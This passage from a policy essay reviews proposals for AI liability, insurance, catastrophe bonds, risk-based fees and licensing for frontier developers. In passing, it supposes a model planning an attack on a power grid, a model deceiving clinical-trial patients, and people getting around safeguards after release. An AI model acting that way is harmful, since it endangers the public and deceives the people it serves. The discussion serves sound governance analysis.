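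Trout's 2025 paper on regulation by insurance collects examples of success and failure. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. But insurers have coached employers more on avoiding discrimination suits than on avoiding discrimination, and have hired lawyers who buried damaging information.

He finds that insurers work harder to prevent losses when their customers are large companies rather than consumers, and when a single loss could be catastrophic, because they can't wait for years of accident data. A concentrated market can also help, because an insurer that pays for safety research loses less of the benefit to competitors. Clear and strict liability also helps. If a developer can avoid paying by persuading a jury that it was careful, its insurer may find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for safety.

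Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that a few major developers buy cover for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He would prefer that they buy it from a single mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Each developer could then vote on the mutual's board and so have some influence over its rivals' safety. He would not let a developer rely only on a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. He doubts that developers would set up a mutual voluntarily, since nuclear operators did so only after Three Mile Island.

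In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that insurers should do the checking that the FRONTIER Act would give to licensed evaluators. He worries that evaluators whom developers choose and pay would be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, whereas a lenient insurer would lose its own money. Under his proposal, the government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent, without needing to know which models were safe. A major new training run or an open release would trigger a fresh assessment.

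Weil concedes that premiums would barely reflect the most extreme risks. If an insurer can lose at most $20 billion, a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster gives it an expected loss of $2 million, which is 2% of the $100 million in expected harm. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, while the government monitored the risks that premiums miss.

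He also argues that many precautions against insurable losses reduce the larger risks too. For example, the weakened safeguards and poor containment in the Hugging Face attack could also allow a much worse incident. His argument seems right for security and monitoring, but less convincing for safeguards against new pathogens, which may prevent very few ordinary claims and so earn the developer little or no discount.

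### Pools, bonds and a government backstop

Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, and Weil's 2024 estimate was about $10 billion. For larger disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

Weil describes a pool in which every frontier developer pays part of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them. If rivals paid only what the responsible developer could not, they would owe $870 billion for the pandemic that killed 100,000 people. Four rivals would each owe about $218 billion, which would probably bankrupt some of them. A workable pool would need to cap each developer's contribution. With a cap of $20 billion, the four rivals would add $80 billion, or 8% of the harm.

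The pool might do more good before a disaster than after one, because each developer could lose $20 billion because of its rivals' conduct. A careless developer would gain little from the pool, since it would lose everything it had before its rivals paid anything, though careful developers would object that they were subsidising careless ones.

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead. A trustee holds the money, and the investors earn a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes towards the losses. Otherwise, investors get it back when the bonds mature. A $10 billion bond could pay all 200 families in the grid example even if the developer was bankrupt.

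Defining the disaster that triggers payment would be hard. A simple trigger, such as five million homes losing power for three days, would release the money quickly, but it would also release it after a storm. If the trigger required proof that a model had contributed, the families might wait years. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had complicated conditions and did not pay out their roughly $196 million until April 2020, when covid had already spread around the world.

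Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect their other investments. An AI catastrophe could bring down share prices at the same time, so investors would demand more interest on bonds that covered one. Bondholders are also unlikely to inspect a developer's safeguards, so the bonds would do more to compensate victims than to prevent disasters. A rising price for this cover would at least be a public sign that investors thought the danger had grown.

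A government backstop could pay for much more. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the federal government shares the cost of extreme losses from terrorism, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Weil suggests that Congress could pass a similar law for AI with a different maximum. In the grid example, a backstop would help the factory owner only if Congress chose to cover lost business.

A free backstop would give developers a reason to take more risk. But Trout argues that the government is already an unpaid insurer, because nobody believes it would refuse to help disaster victims or rescue an essential industry. He proposes that it charge developers a fee for each large training run. If a run carried a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million, and a safeguard that halved the chance would cut the fee by $50 million. This would give developers the same incentive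 as Weil's punitive damages, but it would not depend on a small accident happening or on what the Supreme Court allows.

A fee encourages safer operation only if it reflects the risk. The government's indemnity fee for nuclear plants depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an owner could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays more for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. For example, if the group predicted that 15% of the experts would choose "1 in 10,000" and 30% did, those who chose it would earn a bonus. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others do too. The government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

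This method rewards honesty, but honest experts can all make the same mistake, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check their answers against. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the amount of computing. Two developers with equally large models might then pay the same fee even if one had much better safeguards. Weil opposes a general tax on AI for this reason. The survey would also have to cover each developer's safeguards. A rough fee could still be better than no fee, because charging nothing treats the risk as zero.

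The fees could pay for safety research, which each developer has too little reason to fund because its rivals benefit too. Trout proposes that the government match developers' contributions under a formula that favours projects with wide support. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, the government would raise the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing to $4 million from a single developer.

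### The case for ordinary negligence

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that broad strict liability could hurt the people it should protect. Many already have health or other insurance, and a company's liability insurance would cover some of the same losses again. Customers would bear the extra cost through higher prices. If strict liability prevented $1 billion of harm a year but added $3 billion to customers' insurance costs, they would be $2 billion worse off.

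His argument is strong for the factory owner. Business interruption insurance could cover the owner's lost week if insurers did not exclude AI, whereas strict liability would usually give him nothing. The argument is weaker for the widow, because few people have life insurance anywhere near $10 million, and she may not have been the developer's customer. For the most extreme harms, insurers could run out of money. There may also be less duplication than it appears, since an insurer that pays for a burst pipe can often recover the money from whoever was liable.

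In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) prefers general law to new rules for each technology. He argues that legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, and that large companies tend to shape the rules meant for them. Courts can adapt old principles to new cases without these problems. His warning applies particularly to Trout's proposal, because legislators who listed critical occurrences in 2026 might leave out the danger that mattered in 2028.

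Weil replies that courts cannot announce a rule before a suitable case arrives. This matters little for car accidents, where judges have had thousands of cases to learn from. But if a disaster could kill 100,000 people, developers would not know the rule until after the first one had happened.

### What could a developer do alone?

Developers can act before a statute requires them to. Weil reports that some AI companies already buy insurance for AI agents voluntarily and help develop safety standards linked to insurance. He expects them to buy too little coverage for the largest catastrophes, as Shavell's analysis predicts.

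A developer could go further and make **a binding promise to victims** by signing a contract with an independent trustee. The developer would agree to pay people injured in a catastrophe, up to a stated amount and without proof of carelessness, and those people would have the right to enforce the contract. A promise of $10 billion would cover the 200 families' claims five times over. The contract could also cover the factory owner, whom tort law leaves out.

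**Money held in trust** would make the promise safer. If the developer paid in the $10 billion while it was clearly solvent, its other creditors would find the money much harder to reach in a bankruptcy. The developer could take the money back after, say, twenty years without a disaster. If the trust earned 4% a year and the developer could have earned 10% in its own business, the trust would cost it $600 million a year.

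A developer could **waive defences** in advance by promising not to argue that a criminal's choice relieves it of liability, or that the First Amendment protects the model's output. This would cost nothing until someone sued. It would remove two obstacles to the widow's case, though under negligence law she would still have to prove carelessness. BP set a precedent when it waived its liability cap. The developer would need its insurers' agreement first, because liability policies often exclude obligations that a company takes on voluntarily.

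The board could also put **executive pay at risk** by holding some of it back for ten years and giving it to victims after a catastrophe. British banking rules introduced in 2015 let banks reclaim bonuses for at least seven years. Cash would be a stronger incentive than the developer's own shares, which would add little because they would probably fall after a disaster anyway. An executive with $100 million at stake and a 1% risk of disaster would have an expected loss of $1 million, even if the company's insurers paid all its damages. But executives would also have a reason to hide the model's part in an accident.

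Developers might object that these steps would help less careful rivals, because a company that put $10 billion in a trust would have less to spend on computing. But $600 million would be only about 1% of Anthropic's cloud agreements, which total roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year.

### Harms that no payment can repair

Nobody can compensate the victims of human extinction, but a government could charge developers in advance for the risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, the fee for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion, which a few developers might be able to pay. The fee for a one-in-ten-thousand chance would be $8 trillion, which no developer could pay, so requiring it before training a model would effectively ban the training.

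Under a licensing system, regulators can ban a model more directly, refusing permission before anyone is hurt even if the developer sincerely believes the danger is small. Outside evaluators could have tested the model in the grid example on copies of real control software and found that it could plan the attack. The power to stop deployment after release matters too, because people may discover a way around a model's safeguards only then. Weil himself would consider requiring approval before release, as for new drugs, if small accidents turned out to be too rare for his proposal to work.

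Regulation can also reach conduct that is hard to sue over. If a developer publishes research that helps its rivals catch up, others may rush out unsafe models, but victims of those models could not realistically sue the developer that published the research. *The Limits of Liability* (Weil, 2024) points out that the law often protects governments from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to politics than to damages. Liability would therefore do little if a government took over the leading developers. Criminal law could add pressure on private companies, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems create public harm or systemic risks.

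One advantage of liability is that it does not require anyone in government to know how to make a model safe. A regulator might carefully test whether a model helps with weapons and cyberattacks but never consider whether it could deceive patients in a clinical trial. The patients could still sue, so the developer would have a reason to look for dangers the regulator missed. Regulators can also block useful models out of excessive caution, whereas a developer that pays for harm can release any model whose benefits justify the cost. Liability can also compensate people who are already injured, which an order to stop deployment does not do.

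Scholars disagree about how to combine tort law and regulation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks it should have the main role because it directly addresses the risk that developers impose on other people. Weil's view is more convincing for accidents that developers and insurers can pay for, but the case for relying on regulation is more convincing for catastrophes that nobody could pay for.

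Weil has suggested a compromise in which the regulator decides how much insurance each model needs, and the developer can release the model if an insurer will provide it. This would work for a model that could do $10 billion of damage. But no insurer could offer a large enough policy for a model that could kill millions of people, so the regulator would have to decide whether to allow its release.

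Any law that creates such a regulator should state that approving a model does not bar claims under state law, because evaluators will sometimes pass a dangerous model. If the model used in the grid attack had been licensed, the widow would still need someone to sue.
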